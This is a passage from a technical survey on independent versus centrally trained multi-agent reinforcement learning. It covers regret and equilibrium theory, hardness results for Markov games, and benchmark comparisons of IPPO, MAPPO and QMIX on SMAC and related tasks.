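where σ^(t) is the players' strategies in round t and V_i is player i's expected payoff. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero. The best-known example, Hedge, keeps a weight for each action, multiplies it after every round by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's payoff, and plays actions in proportion to their weights. In a one-shot game, meaning a game with a single state, its regret grows no faster than √T whatever the opponents do. Four times as many rounds therefore halve the guaranteed regret per round.

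If every player has low regret, their average play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over joint strategies where no player gains by committing to one fixed strategy in advance while the others follow the draw. To prove this, suppose each player's regret over T rounds is at most εT, pick one of the rounds at random, and let everyone play that round's strategies. The most a player can gain by ignoring the draw is their regret divided by T, which is at most ε. The argument also works in reverse, so *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) notes that a low-regret sequence and an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium are equivalent.

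Two drivers meet at a crossing. If one goes and the other waits, the one who goes gets 2 and the one who waits gets 1. Both get 0 if both wait and −10 if both go. If a coin toss decides who goes, each driver averages 1.5. If the other driver still followed the coin, a driver who always went would average (2 − 10)/2 = −4, and one who always waited would average (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, so following the coin is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Independent learners have no coin, but the history of their joint play can correlate their actions in the same way.

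The guarantee covers average play, not the players' latest strategies, which may cycle as they do in matching pennies.

### What changes when there are states

In a Markov game, a strategy is a whole policy. Running Hedge with each policy as a single action in a one-shot game is impractical because there are too many policies. With 10 states, 10 steps and 2 actions, there are 2^100 deterministic Markov policies, which depend only on the current state and step, and far more policies that also use the history.

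The regret test would be much weaker if it left out policies with memory. Foster and colleagues give an example with one state and two steps. Player 1 earns ½ in the first step if the opponent plays action 1, and another ½ in the second step if the two players' actions match. The opponent picks at random in the first step and repeats that action in the second. Every Markov policy earns player 1 an average of ½. A policy with memory can use the first reward to predict the opponent's second action, and earns an average of ¾. Player 1 could therefore have no regret against Markov policies and still miss a third of the available payoff.

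No efficient algorithm can guarantee low regret in a Markov game against arbitrary opponents. Foster and colleagues therefore consider a weaker goal, an efficient algorithm that gives every player low regret when all of them run it independently. Independent learners can reach an equilibrium in some classes of game, two of which matter most for the comparison with joint training.

### Games with a common potential

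A Markov potential game has one function Φ of the joint policy that captures every player's incentives. Whenever one player changes its policy, Φ changes by the same amount as that player's own value:

$$V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) = \Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$$

Fully cooperative games belong to this class, with the team's value as Φ. So do some games with separate rewards, such as certain games where players compete for shared resources.

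In a Markov potential game, the gradient of player i's value with respect to its own policy equals the gradient of the potential function Φ with respect to that policy. So if each player takes a small step up its own gradient, the joint policy takes a step up the gradient of Φ, even though no player computes Φ. Leonardos and colleagues proved in 2021 that independent policy gradient converges in these games to a Nash equilibrium, where the players randomise separately. The result assumes that every player sees the full state.

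A Nash equilibrium need not be a good outcome. In the climbing game, the potential function Φ is the payoff table, and Claus and Boutilier's learners got stuck at a joint action with a payoff of 7. That joint action is a Nash equilibrium, so the result is consistent with a theorem that guarantees convergence only to some equilibrium.

A perfect central critic would not fix this. If the agents can see the state, the critic would estimate the gradient of the same team value with respect to the same separate policies, so with exact gradients the centrally trained agents would make the same policy updates as independent learners. A central critic's advantage must come from less noisy estimates or from information that the agents lack.

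*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) relaxes the assumption of an exact potential. When a player changes its policy, the change in the potential can differ from the change in that player's expected cost by up to α. Each player sees the state and its own realised cost, but nothing about the other players. The paper bounds the Nash gap, which is how much a player could still gain by changing its policy alone, averaged over training. If players hold their policies fixed while they collect samples, the part of the bound that depends on training time T shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much experience. If they update after every step, it shrinks as T^(−2/15), and halving it takes about 180 times as much.

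Other parts of the bound do not shrink and depend on α, on any bias in the players' estimates and on how strongly one player's action affects the next state. The result is therefore most informative when the game is close to a true potential game and no single player has much effect on the next state. The bound is on an average over training, so it does not guarantee that the final policies are near an equilibrium.

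Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, drop the assumption that players see the state. Each player acts on a window of its most recent observations and actions. This requires filter stability, which means that two different beliefs about the hidden state move closer by a fixed proportion with each new observation, so old information quickly loses its value. The number of samples and the amount of computation are then quasi-polynomial (more than any polynomial but much less than exponential), and neither grows exponentially with the number of players.

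This result allows fully cooperative rewards, but it requires each player's own state to depend only on that player's actions, and most cooperative benchmarks violate this condition. Two robots with separate positions and a joint reward would meet it, but two robots pushing the same door would not, because the door's movement depends on both of them. The StarCraft tasks also violate it, since one unit's attack changes another unit's health. Theorems of this kind therefore cannot explain IPPO's good results on those tasks.

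### Two opponents

Two-player zero-sum games are the other main class with positive results, which hold for learning rules that avoid cycling. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich proved in 2020 that independent policy gradient reaches an equilibrium if one player learns much more slowly than the other. The slower player then always faces an opponent that has already adapted to it, so improving its payoff also improves its worst-case payoff. Sayin and colleagues proved convergence for a form of independent Q-learning in 2021.

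Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, proves a stronger kind of result, which covers the players' current policies and not just an average of past ones. Each player sees the states, its own actions and its own payoffs. The duality gap, which is the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating, shrinks as t^(−1/4), where t counts steps of play. The earlier bound under the same conditions was slightly worse than t^(−1/9), so halving the bound now takes 16 times as many steps instead of more than 500 times as many.

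The algorithm treats each state as a small matrix game whose payoffs combine the immediate reward with the estimated value of the next state. Because these payoffs change with the value estimates, learning in a rarely visited state could fall behind. The players therefore hold the value estimates fixed until they have visited every state at least once, and then change them by a limited amount. An added penalty keeps each policy away from the extremes, where players overshoot in matching pennies. The penalty fades more slowly while the value estimates are still inaccurate.

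These players are less isolated than "independent" suggests, because both see the same states and, in a zero-sum game, each can infer the other's reward from its own. If they start from the same initial values and run the same algorithm, they compute identical value estimates without communicating. The theorem also assumes that every state remains reachable within a bounded expected time, whatever the players do. A game in which a move can permanently close off part of the map would violate that assumption.

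### Why general games are hard

Outside these special classes, the answer to the question of Foster and colleagues is no. Their three main theorems rule out low regret towards policies with memory under different conditions:

| Game | Policies the algorithm may produce | Assumption | What the theorem rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, rules known | Independent Markov policies | PPAD ≠ P | Any polynomial-time algorithm |
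| Three players, rules known | Independent policies, with memory allowed | PPAD ⊄ RP | Any polynomial-time algorithm |
| m players, rules unknown | Independent policies, with memory allowed | None | Any algorithm that makes fewer than exponentially many queries in m |

PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but no fast method for finding it is known. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game is among the hardest problems in the class. The assumption in the first row is that PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, and the assumption in the second is that they have none even if the algorithm can use randomness.

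The proof of the first theorem turns a low-regret algorithm into a method for finding Nash equilibria:

1. Take any two-player one-shot game G with n actions per player. Build a Markov game in which the players play G n times in a row, with payoffs divided by n. The state records their actions, so each player can see what the other did.
2. Suppose an efficient algorithm produces T pairs of independent policies with low regret. Drawing one pair at random and playing it for a whole episode is then an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.
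3. Suppose also that none of the strategy pairs these policies prescribe, at any step in any state, is close to a Nash equilibrium of G. One player can then do better by watching the opponent for a few rounds, working out which of the T policies is probably in use, and playing the best response for the rest of the episode. This contradicts low regret.
4. So at least one of the prescribed strategy pairs is close to a Nash equilibrium of G. Checking all of them takes polynomial time, which gives a fast algorithm for a problem assumed to have none.

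Step 3 requires memory. In one-shot matching pennies, a fixed strategy cannot exploit an opponent that cycles, because it would need to know where in the cycle the opponent is. If the opponent kept the same policy for a whole episode, a player with memory could identify that policy from the opponent's moves and exploit it. The number of observations needed to distinguish T candidate policies grows with the logarithm of T, so the argument fails only when T is exponentially large.

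If the algorithm can produce policies with memory, the players could punish anyone who deviates, and the threat might sustain a sequence that contains no Nash equilibrium of G. To prevent this, Foster and colleagues add a third player, the "kibitzer" (Yiddish for an onlooker who gives advice). The kibitzer names a player and an action. It earns whatever that player would gain by switching to the action, and the player loses the same amount. The kibitzer can always earn at least zero, so the others cannot punish it. Whether the hardness result holds for two players with memory remains open.

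The theorem in the last row does not rely on any unproved assumption. Each query returns the exact rewards and next-state probabilities for one joint action in one state, which is more than a learner normally observes. Even so, the number of queries must grow exponentially with the number of players. In one-shot games, by contrast, the regret of standard no-regret algorithms does not depend on the number of players.

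### Central training does not remove the barrier

The reduction does not depend on how the algorithm found its T policies. The same barrier would therefore apply to a central program with the complete rules of the game, if it had to produce a modest number of joint policies that the players carry out with separate randomness. Centralised training with decentralised execution has this form. A method such as MAPPO ends with one set of separate policies, which is the case T = 1, and that set would have to be an approximate Nash equilibrium.

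The hard games involve conflicting interests, so their difficulty is not an argument against joint training for teams. In a fully cooperative game with a visible state and a few players, a central learner can directly find the best joint policy, which is also an equilibrium.

Shared randomness, such as a random seed that all players receive before an episode, removes the barrier in general games. In V-learning, a method from 2021, the players first learn independently, with no common random numbers. Afterwards they use shared random bits to choose which of their stored policies to follow, and they choose again during the episode, so an opponent that watches for a few rounds can no longer predict what they will do next. The resulting behaviour is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, which V-learning finds in polynomial time. This does not contradict the theorems, because writing the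 equilibrium as a mixture of independent policies could require exponentially many of them.

Players who share randomness can also keep regret growth to T^(2/3) by spending the first T^(2/3) episodes on V-learning and the rest on playing its output. If PPAD ≠ P, the independent V-learning phase cannot have low regret by itself. A common random seed therefore helps an algorithm more than central training does if the agents must later randomise separately.

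Restricting the game and the policies that count as deviations also avoids the barrier. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) studies players who each control a separate state process and affect one another only through rewards, which can take any form. Average regret falls roughly as T^(−1/2), and the bound depends on the size of each player's own state space instead of the joint one. Regret is measured only against fixed policies that depend on the player's own current state. The proof of Foster and colleagues needs a state that reveals the opponent's actions and a deviating player with memory, and this setting has neither.

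### Slow convergence without any coordination

Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, still measure regret against policies with memory, a demanding test, and accept slow learning. Their players share no random numbers, messages or policies. The main difficulty is that changes in early play alter how often the players reach each later state, so the importance of later decisions keeps shifting in ways no player can observe.

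The solution is to make early decisions change slowly and later ones quickly. In a game of H steps trained for T episodes, the learning rate at step h is proportional to

$$T^{-\alpha_h}, \qquad \alpha_h = \frac{3(H-h)+1}{3H+1}$$

With three steps and 10,000 episodes, the learning rates are about 0.0016, 0.025 and 0.4 times a common constant. The policies for the early steps then change so little that the learning problem at the later steps is nearly stable.

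In an H-step game, the distance from a coarse correlated equilibrium shrinks as T^(−3/(3H+1)), where T is the number of episodes. This is T^(−3/4) in a one-step game, but in a ten-step game halving the error takes about 1,300 times as many episodes. Discounting makes rewards in the far future nearly irrelevant, so the algorithm can truncate a long game. The number of episodes needed is then quasi-polynomial in the accuracy instead of exponential in the length of the game. Even so, with γ = 0.9, costs between 0 and 1 per step and a target error of 0.1, the algorithm has to plan 51 steps ahead, and the bound exceeds 10^66 episodes.

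The version with no restrictions on the game gives each player, after every episode, the exact value of each of its actions in every state, which the player could not calculate from its own experience. The other version uses only each player's own experience, but it requires every state to have at least some minimum probability of being reached whenever the players keep exploring. Yorulmaz and colleagues tested both on four small games, running the first for 1,000 episodes and the second for 500,000. The distance from equilibrium fell in all four games under both versions, so the worst-case bound may be far too pessimistic for simple problems.

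They also adapt the reduction of Foster and colleagues to discounted games. For any fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm, even a centralized one, can produce a polynomially long list of independent policies with error below a threshold that shrinks polynomially with the size of the game. Together the two results suggest that quasi-polynomial complexity is close to the best possible, although a gap remains between the bounds.

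The hardness result assumes "ETH for PPAD", a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns a problem in which two small programs describe a very large network by giving the next and the previous point for any point. Given one end of a line in the network, the task is to find another end. The hypothesis, as stated in Rubinstein's *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016), is that this takes time 2^Ω̃(n) for programs of size n, where the tilde allows the exponent to be smaller than n by powers of log n. Rubinstein proved that, if the hypothesis holds, finding approximate Nash equilibria of two-player games requires quasi-polynomial time. The discounted result builds on that theorem.

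In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns the logic problem 3-SAT, with an algorithm that takes time 2^O(n log log n / √log n), according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). ETH for PPAD survives in its original wording because the tilde in its bound allows for a saving this small, as Deng, Li and colleagues note in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026). The stricter wording in Yorulmaz and colleagues, which omits the tilde, does not survive.

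## Benchmark comparisons on cooperative tasks

The convergence theorems do not cover neural networks learning from partial observations in large environments. Most of the evidence for that setting comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which researchers compare scores. Between about 2018 and 2020, that evidence seemed to favour joint training. The usual deep independent learner was IQL with a neural network in place of the table. It generally scored below QMIX on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), the most popular cooperative benchmark. Non-stationarity was a ready explanation, and most new work went into better joint value functions.

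### How SMAC works

SMAC consists of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each friendly unit is a separate agent, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. At each step, an agent can move or choose a target to attack (or heal, if it is a healing unit). It observes only the units within a fixed radius and cannot send messages. The whole team receives one reward, and *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard formula as the damage done to enemies, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. Agents therefore get feedback as soon as they first damage an enemy, long before the battle ends.

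Most map names list the units. On 3s5z, each side has three stalkers, which shoot, and five zealots, which fight at close range. On 6h_vs_8z, six hydralisks face eight zealots. Some maps require a particular tactic. On corridor, six zealots must block a narrow passage or 24 zerglings will surround them. On 3s_vs_5z, three stalkers have to keep retreating and shooting so that five zealots never catch them, which players call kiting. Concentrating fire on one enemy at a time helps on almost every map.

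During training, joint methods can also read a global state with the position, health and weapon status of every unit. Researchers usually report the win rate over a set of test battles against the game's built-in AI, so two methods with similar win rates may not play equally well.

### Independent PPO and the critic's input

In 2020, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues challenged the prevailing view by testing IPPO on 16 SMAC maps with the enemy at its hardest setting. After 10 million steps, IPPO's median win rate was 80 per cent on corridor, 60 per cent on 6h_vs_8z and 90 per cent on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. An early version of MAPPO had reached 0, 9 and 80 per cent. IPPO also beat QMIX on all three maps, and it was stronger and generally more stable than IQL.

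The MAPPO figures came from an anonymous manuscript, so another team had chosen MAPPO's settings. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tuned IPPO lightly for each map, varying the network, the number of passes over the data and the mini-batch size (512 to 4,096 samples) while keeping the discount factor and clipping limit fixed. To check whether the gap came only from tuning, they gave their own IPPO a critic that saw the full state, and this version did substantially worse on a selection of hard maps. They attributed much of IPPO's advantage over older independent learners to PPO's clipping and suggested that these maps lacked the traps found in small matrix games.

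Yu and colleagues replied in 2021 that the form of the critic's input mattered a great deal. They compared several forms for MAPPO:

- All agents' observations joined end to end. This input grows with the team, and it worked poorly, especially on maps with many agents.
- The global state that SMAC provides. This did better but fell short on the harder maps, probably because it leaves out facts about the individual agent, such as its identity and which enemies it can currently attack.
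- The global state plus the agent's own observation. This did well on most maps.
- The same combination with duplicate features removed. This did at least as well, and clearly better on a few maps.

With the last of these inputs, MAPPO went from losing every game on the corridor map to winning all of them. The table shows the 2020 figures next to the 2021 figures, which are medians over six training runs of up to 10 million steps.

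| Map | IPPO, 2020 | Early MAPPO, 2020 | IPPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 | QMIX, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80% | 0% | 98.4% | 100% | 84.4% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60% | 9% | 84.4% | 88.3% | 9.4% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90% | 80% | 82.8% | 84.4% | 82.8% |

In Yu and colleagues' comparison on 23 maps, IPPO lost its earlier lead over MAPPO, and the two scored within a few points of each other on almost every map. The main exception was 27m_vs_30m, the map with the largest team, where MAPPO won 93.8 per cent of games, IPPO 69.5 per cent and QMIX 39.1 per cent. Yu and colleagues tuned QMIX with as large a search as they used for the PPO methods, and both PPO methods matched or beat it on most maps.

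Other benchmarks help to show when the central critic is useful. In the Google football tasks, every player observes the full state, so IPPO and MAPPO are the same algorithm. That algorithm scored in 88 per cent of attempts in a three-against-one attack, compared with 8 per cent for QMIX. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. MAPPO's critic received the hidden cards as input during training. This gave no advantage with two players, where IPPO averaged 24.00 and MAPPO 23.89, but with five players IPPO averaged 20.75 and MAPPO 23.04.

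### Where independent learners lost

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2021) was the broadest comparison of the period, covering nine algorithms on 25 tasks. Three of the algorithms were independent: IQL, IPPO and IA2C, a simpler relative of IPPO without clipping. The other six were VDN, QMIX, COMA, MADDPG, MAPPO and MAA2C, which is IA2C with a central critic. The tasks were repeated matrix games, navigation by simulated particles, five SMAC maps, level-based foraging and a robot warehouse.

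In the warehouse, robots fetch requested shelves, and the team earns a reward only when a shelf reaches its workstation. Each robot sees only the 3 × 3 block of cells around it. For selected tasks, the table gives each method's average return over five runs at its best point in training. On SMAC, a return of about 20 corresponds to winning nearly every battle.

| Task | IQL | IPPO | QMIX | MAPPO |
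|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles: Speaker-Listener | −18.4 | −13.1 | −11.6 | −10.7 |
| SMAC: 3s5z | 16.4 | 13.4 | 19.7 | 20.4 |
| SMAC: MMM2 | 13.7 | 11.4 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| SMAC: 3s_vs_5z | 21.2 | 19.4 | 16.0 | 18.2 |
| Foraging: 15 × 15 grid, 4 agents, 5 items | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Warehouse: tiny, 2 robots | 0.3 | 20.2 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
| Warehouse: tiny, 4 robots | 0.7 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 49.4 |

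Independent learners were most clearly worse than jointly trained ones when agents had to coordinate closely but could not see the information they needed. In Speaker-Listener, one agent knows the target but can only send signals, while the other can move but does not know where to go. In the warehouse, four robots can block one another in narrow passages that none of them can see in full. With only two robots, which rarely meet, IPPO did nearly as well as MAPPO. IA2C and MAA2C, which differ in their critics, followed the same pattern. In most foraging tasks, where agents can see the whole grid, the central critic made little difference.

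Sparse rewards hurt a different set of methods. In the warehouse, the jointly trained QMIX and VDN did as badly as IQL, while IPPO learned to deliver shelves. Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that value decomposition needs frequent rewards to divide the team's value among the agents. IPPO can also fail when rewards are sparse. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025), it won no games on the easy SMAC map 3m with sparse rewards, whereas in Yu and colleagues' tests it won every game there with the usual rewards for damage and kills.

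Another weakness of IQL is that it learns from a replay buffer, a store of old experience in which its partners behave as they did before their latest updates. IPPO and IA2C learn only from recent play, so their data are closer to their partners' current behavior.

Joint training did not solve the repeated matrix games. The best possible total over 25 rounds of the climbing game is 275, but IPPO, MAPPO, VDN and QMIX all averaged 175, equivalent to earning the suboptimal payoff of 7 in every round. In the penalty game with any negative penalty, all nine methods ended at about 50 out of 250, the total from making the safe choice every round.

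### Does SMAC test coordination?

The near-tie between IPPO and MAPPO on SMAC would mean little if the maps did not require agents to react to one another. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) tested whether they do by training policies that received only the agent's identity and the current timestep. Such an "open-loop" policy cannot respond to anything in the battle, so it replays a more or less fixed sequence of moves.

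On several maps, including 3s5z and 2s3z, an open-loop version of MAPPO did as well as one with normal observations. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m it did considerably worse but still won often. An open-loop version of QMIX did well on some of the maps where open-loop MAPPO failed. At least one of the two open-loop versions learned a good policy on every map except corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 5m_vs_6m.

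This happens because SMAC battles start from the same positions with the same units, and the rest of the battle varies little. If nothing is random, the best plan is a fixed sequence of actions. Each agent knows the time, so it can carry out its part without seeing its team-mates. Ellis and colleagues confirmed this by predicting QMIX's value estimates from the timestep alone, with an error of 5 to 10 per cent for most of an episode.

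The objection does not show that SMAC needs no coordination, because a script for concentrating fire or blocking a corridor is still a joint plan that the agents have to find during training. The three maps behind the 2020 IPPO result are also among the four where scripts failed, so the open-loop test does not undermine that result. A second criticism from Ellis and colleagues is a stronger challenge to it. Units in SMAC can see further than they can shoot, and enemies start nearby, so an agent usually observes what it needs and a central critic adds little information. A tie on these maps is therefore weak evidence about tasks in which agents lack information that their partners have.

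Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, add that SMAC rewards fighting skills, such as surviving attacks, more than joint exploration or acting at the same moment. They ran eleven joint methods on cooperative tasks without opponents, and several that had led on SMAC did worse than simpler baselines. The baselines' ranking varied by task. In a small kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, MAPPO scored 280 and QMIX 0, while in a cooperative version of Pong with image observations, QMIX scored 200 and MAPPO 13. The study included no independent learners, so it helps assess SMAC as a general test but doesn't directly test the case for independent learning.

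### SMACv2

Ellis and colleagues redesigned the benchmark so that scripts would fail. SMACv2 draws each team's unit types at random for every battle and randomises the starting positions, either placing the teams on opposite sides of the map or surrounding the agents in the middle. Units have sight and attack ranges close to those in the real game instead of one range for all. The scenarios cover the game's three races and run from 5 against 5 units to 20 against 23.

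The open-loop policy could not learn any of the new scenarios. Over three runs of 10 million steps, QMIX generally did best. It beat MAPPO by a large margin on two scenarios and had similar final results on most of the others. MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically, so the central critic seemed to add nothing even after the redesign had removed the scripts.

Ellis and colleagues also built a harder variant in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to see it afterwards. The others have to infer its position from their teammate's actions. QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of these scenarios when all agents could see every enemy in range, but struggled when only the first spotter could. Central information during training should help most in this restricted setting, but the comparison did not include IPPO.

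### The ranking in 2025 and 2026

In newer comparisons, QMIX still mostly outperforms IQL. IPPO and MAPPO perform similarly on small teams, but MAPPO does better on larger teams and in tasks with more hidden information. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao and Xie, 2025) compares the average win rates of IPPO and MAPPO on SMACv2, using five runs of 10 million steps for each algorithm.

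| SMACv2 scenario | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Terran, 5 against 5 | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 37.5% | 42.3% |
| Protoss, 10 against 10 | 38.0% | 53.0% |
| Terran, 10 against 10 | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Zerg, 10 against 10 | 21.8% | 39.8% |

Both methods average 49.8 per cent over the three small scenarios, but over the three larger ones MAPPO averages 44.3 per cent and IPPO 31.5. This gap fits the Hanabi scores and the result on 27m_vs_30m, but it conflicts with the near-identical curves that Ellis and colleagues found on the same scenarios. Team size alone is not enough to produce the gap. On the original SMAC maps, Zhao and Xie's IPPO tied with MAPPO in a team of 25 marines and beat it, 98.8 per cent to 87.0, with ten marines against eleven. A larger team may matter mainly when each agent also has to cope with unfamiliar units and positions.

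Zhao and Xie's own joint training algorithm, MACA, beat both, winning between 63 and 79 per cent of games on each of the six SMACv2 scenarios. Its critic estimates how much an agent contributed alone, as part of the whole team and as part of a group of closely linked agents. When they kept the new critic network but used MAPPO's ordinary advantage, the win rate on the larger Protoss scenario fell from 75.8 per cent to 55.8, close to MAPPO's. Most of the gain therefore came from credit assignment rather than a more powerful network. The comparison may favour MACA, since researchers have more reason to tune their own method than its rivals.

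In *TABX*, Lee, Oh and Lee (2026) directly varied the amount of hidden information in a battle simulator of the same name, where units see only a fan-shaped area in front of them and can hide in bushes. Over eight scenarios and five runs, IPPO beat MAPPO in three scenarios. In two of these, an agent's own view was enough to judge how the battle was going. In two other scenarios, where enemies started hidden or out of sight, MAPPO's critic was much more accurate than IPPO's when their estimates were compared with the returns from long simulations. Across the experiments, lower critic error went with higher returns (a correlation of −0.82). When the trained teams fought one another, MAPPO had the best average record. Lee and colleagues describe these experiments as mainly illustrative, but the design is useful because it changes what the agents can see while keeping the type of task the same.

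*TongSIM* (2025) includes a smaller test in a simulated rescue task with five agents, where MAPPO earned 19.24 per agent and IPPO 14.75.

### Tuning, seeds and code

The same algorithm can score very differently on the same map in different papers. On 6h_vs_8z, QMIX won 9.4 per cent of games in tests by Yu and colleagues and 58.6 per cent in *MAGIC* (2026), a paper that proposes a new joint method. On corridor, *MAGIC* reported lower scores than Yu and colleagues, with QMIX at 48.2 per cent instead of 84.4 and MAPPO at 54.8 instead of about 100. On 3s5z, IPPO won about 97 per cent of games for Yu and colleagues and 99 per cent for Zhao and Xie. It scored only 13.4 out of about 20 on that map for Papoudakis and colleagues, although they used the map to tune every method for SMAC and trained IPPO for 40 million steps. Code, settings and training length can each cause such shifts, so comparing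 IPPO's score from one paper with MAPPO's from another may measure a difference between code bases rather than algorithms.

The number of training runs, or seeds, matters because some runs fail completely. On 6h_vs_8z, Yu and colleagues report a median win rate of 84.4 per cent for IPPO, with a standard deviation of 33.3 points. Six runs with win rates of 90, 88, 86, 84, 20 and 10 per cent would give a similar median of 85 and standard deviation of 34, but a mean of only 63. The median alone would make the method look reliable even though a third of its runs failed, and the mean alone would hide how well the other runs did. These studies typically use three to six runs per method, which is too few to rank methods that differ by only a few points.

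Researchers also have to decide how much training to give each algorithm. QMIX and IQL reuse old experience, whereas PPO methods discard most of theirs after each update. Yu and colleagues gave all of them the same limit of 10 million steps on SMAC. Papoudakis and colleagues gave PPO and the other methods without a replay buffer ten times as many steps, because these methods need more data but do not generally run more slowly. Computing time can differ greatly for the same number of steps. In the foraging tasks of Papadopoulos and colleagues, QMIX took about eight hours and MAPPO about two.

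Hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, can affect results more than the choice of algorithm. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that they had a stronger effect than the algorithm in 9 of 18 tasks. Giving the critic a higher learning rate than the policy often improved cooperation, yet most public code sets the two equal. Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO is similarly sensitive to how its data is split. With four mini-batches per pass, it failed on every map they selected for the test, while with one it had its best result on 22 of 23 maps. A benchmark that runs every method on default settings may therefore mostly favor methods whose defaults suit the task.

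## Experiments on why independent PPO works

On the StarCraft maps, IPPO beat older independent learners such as IQL and roughly tied with MAPPO. These results may have different causes. The usual explanation for IPPO's advantage over the older learners is clipping, PPO's limit on how far one update can move a policy. Its tie with MAPPO depends on what a central critic adds to learning. IPPO also normally shares parameters between agents, which makes both results harder to explain.

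### Clipping

Suppose the clipping limit ε is 0.2 and the old policy chose an action half the time. The gradient of PPO's objective for that action becomes zero once the action's probability rises to 0.6, if its advantage is positive, or falls to 0.4, if its advantage is negative. If an update moves the probability in the wrong direction, the gradient doesn't vanish, so later steps can correct the mistake.

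Independent PPO (IPPO) limits how far each agent's policy can move in one update by clipping it, so the environment that any one agent faces should change only a little between batches of experience. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proposed this as the reason for IPPO's success and tested it by removing parts of the algorithm on six SMAC maps. IPPO also clips its critic, which limits how far a value estimate can move in one update. With both kinds of clipping removed, IPPO is a variant of the older independent actor-critic (IAC), and it did poorly on all six maps. Policy clipping was essential, while value clipping helped only on some maps, including corridor and MMM2.

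The researchers lowered IAC's learning rate to test whether clipping helps PPO simply by making it learn more slowly and therefore more steadily. IAC still did not match IPPO. A lower learning rate shrinks every update, whereas clipping mainly restrains the large ones.

The ablation shows that IPPO needs clipping, but it doesn't establish that this is because its partners are learning. Single-agent PPO can also depend heavily on the form of its objective. Training one agent beside frozen partners, with and without clipping, would separate the two explanations, but the ablation did not include this test.

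Experiments with MAPPO fit the idea that team-mates must change slowly. Yu and colleagues varied the clipping parameter ε on SMAC. At 0.05, MAPPO learned more slowly on several maps, but its final results were consistently high and varied less between runs. Values of 0.2 and above often led to worse policies, although 0.2 is a common choice for single agents. Too many passes over each batch of data also hurt performance. Tens of passes are common in single-agent control, but on SMAC 15 passes left MAPPO with a suboptimal policy, while 5 or 10 worked well. On the two easiest particle tasks, 15 passes did no harm and sped up learning. MAPPO thus needs limits on policy change much like those IPPO needs, despite its central critic.

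### Limiting the whole team's change

PPO grew out of trust-region methods, which keep each new policy close to the old one. The single-agent theorem behind these methods guarantees that a new policy's return is at least the old return plus an estimated gain, minus a penalty that grows with the square of the policy change. For a small enough change, the gain can outweigh the penalty. The theorem assumes a fixed environment, which independent learners do not have.

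Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, extended the analysis to agents that all update at once. They split the change in one agent's environment into N parts, one for each agent's policy update, and added up the effects. For agent k they obtain

$$J_k'\ \ge\ J_k+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(U_1+\dots+U_N-\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\xi N\alpha\Big)$$

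Here J_k and J_k′ are agent k's expected returns before and after the updates, U_j is the estimated gain from agent j's update, and ξ is the largest possible advantage. α is the sum of all the agents' policy changes, each measured by total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. For example, a policy that goes from 50–50 to 60–40 between two actions has changed by 0.1.

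α stays below a limit δ if each agent changes by no more than δ/N. The table compares a fixed limit per agent with a shared limit of 0.5 for the team. The percentages are upper bounds on the chance that the update changes at least one agent's action.

| Agents | Total change if each moves 0.1 | Chance that someone acts differently | Limit per agent for a total of 0.5 | Chance that someone acts differently |
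|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 19% | 0.25 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 41% | 0.1 | 41% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 65% | 0.05 | 40% |
| 27 | 2.7 | 94% | 0.019 | 40% |

With a fixed limit, at least one team-mate of an agent in a team of 27 would almost always have changed its behaviour. Clipping can enforce the tighter limit, because an agent's policy changes by at most ε if all its probability ratios stay between 1/(1+ε) and 1+ε.

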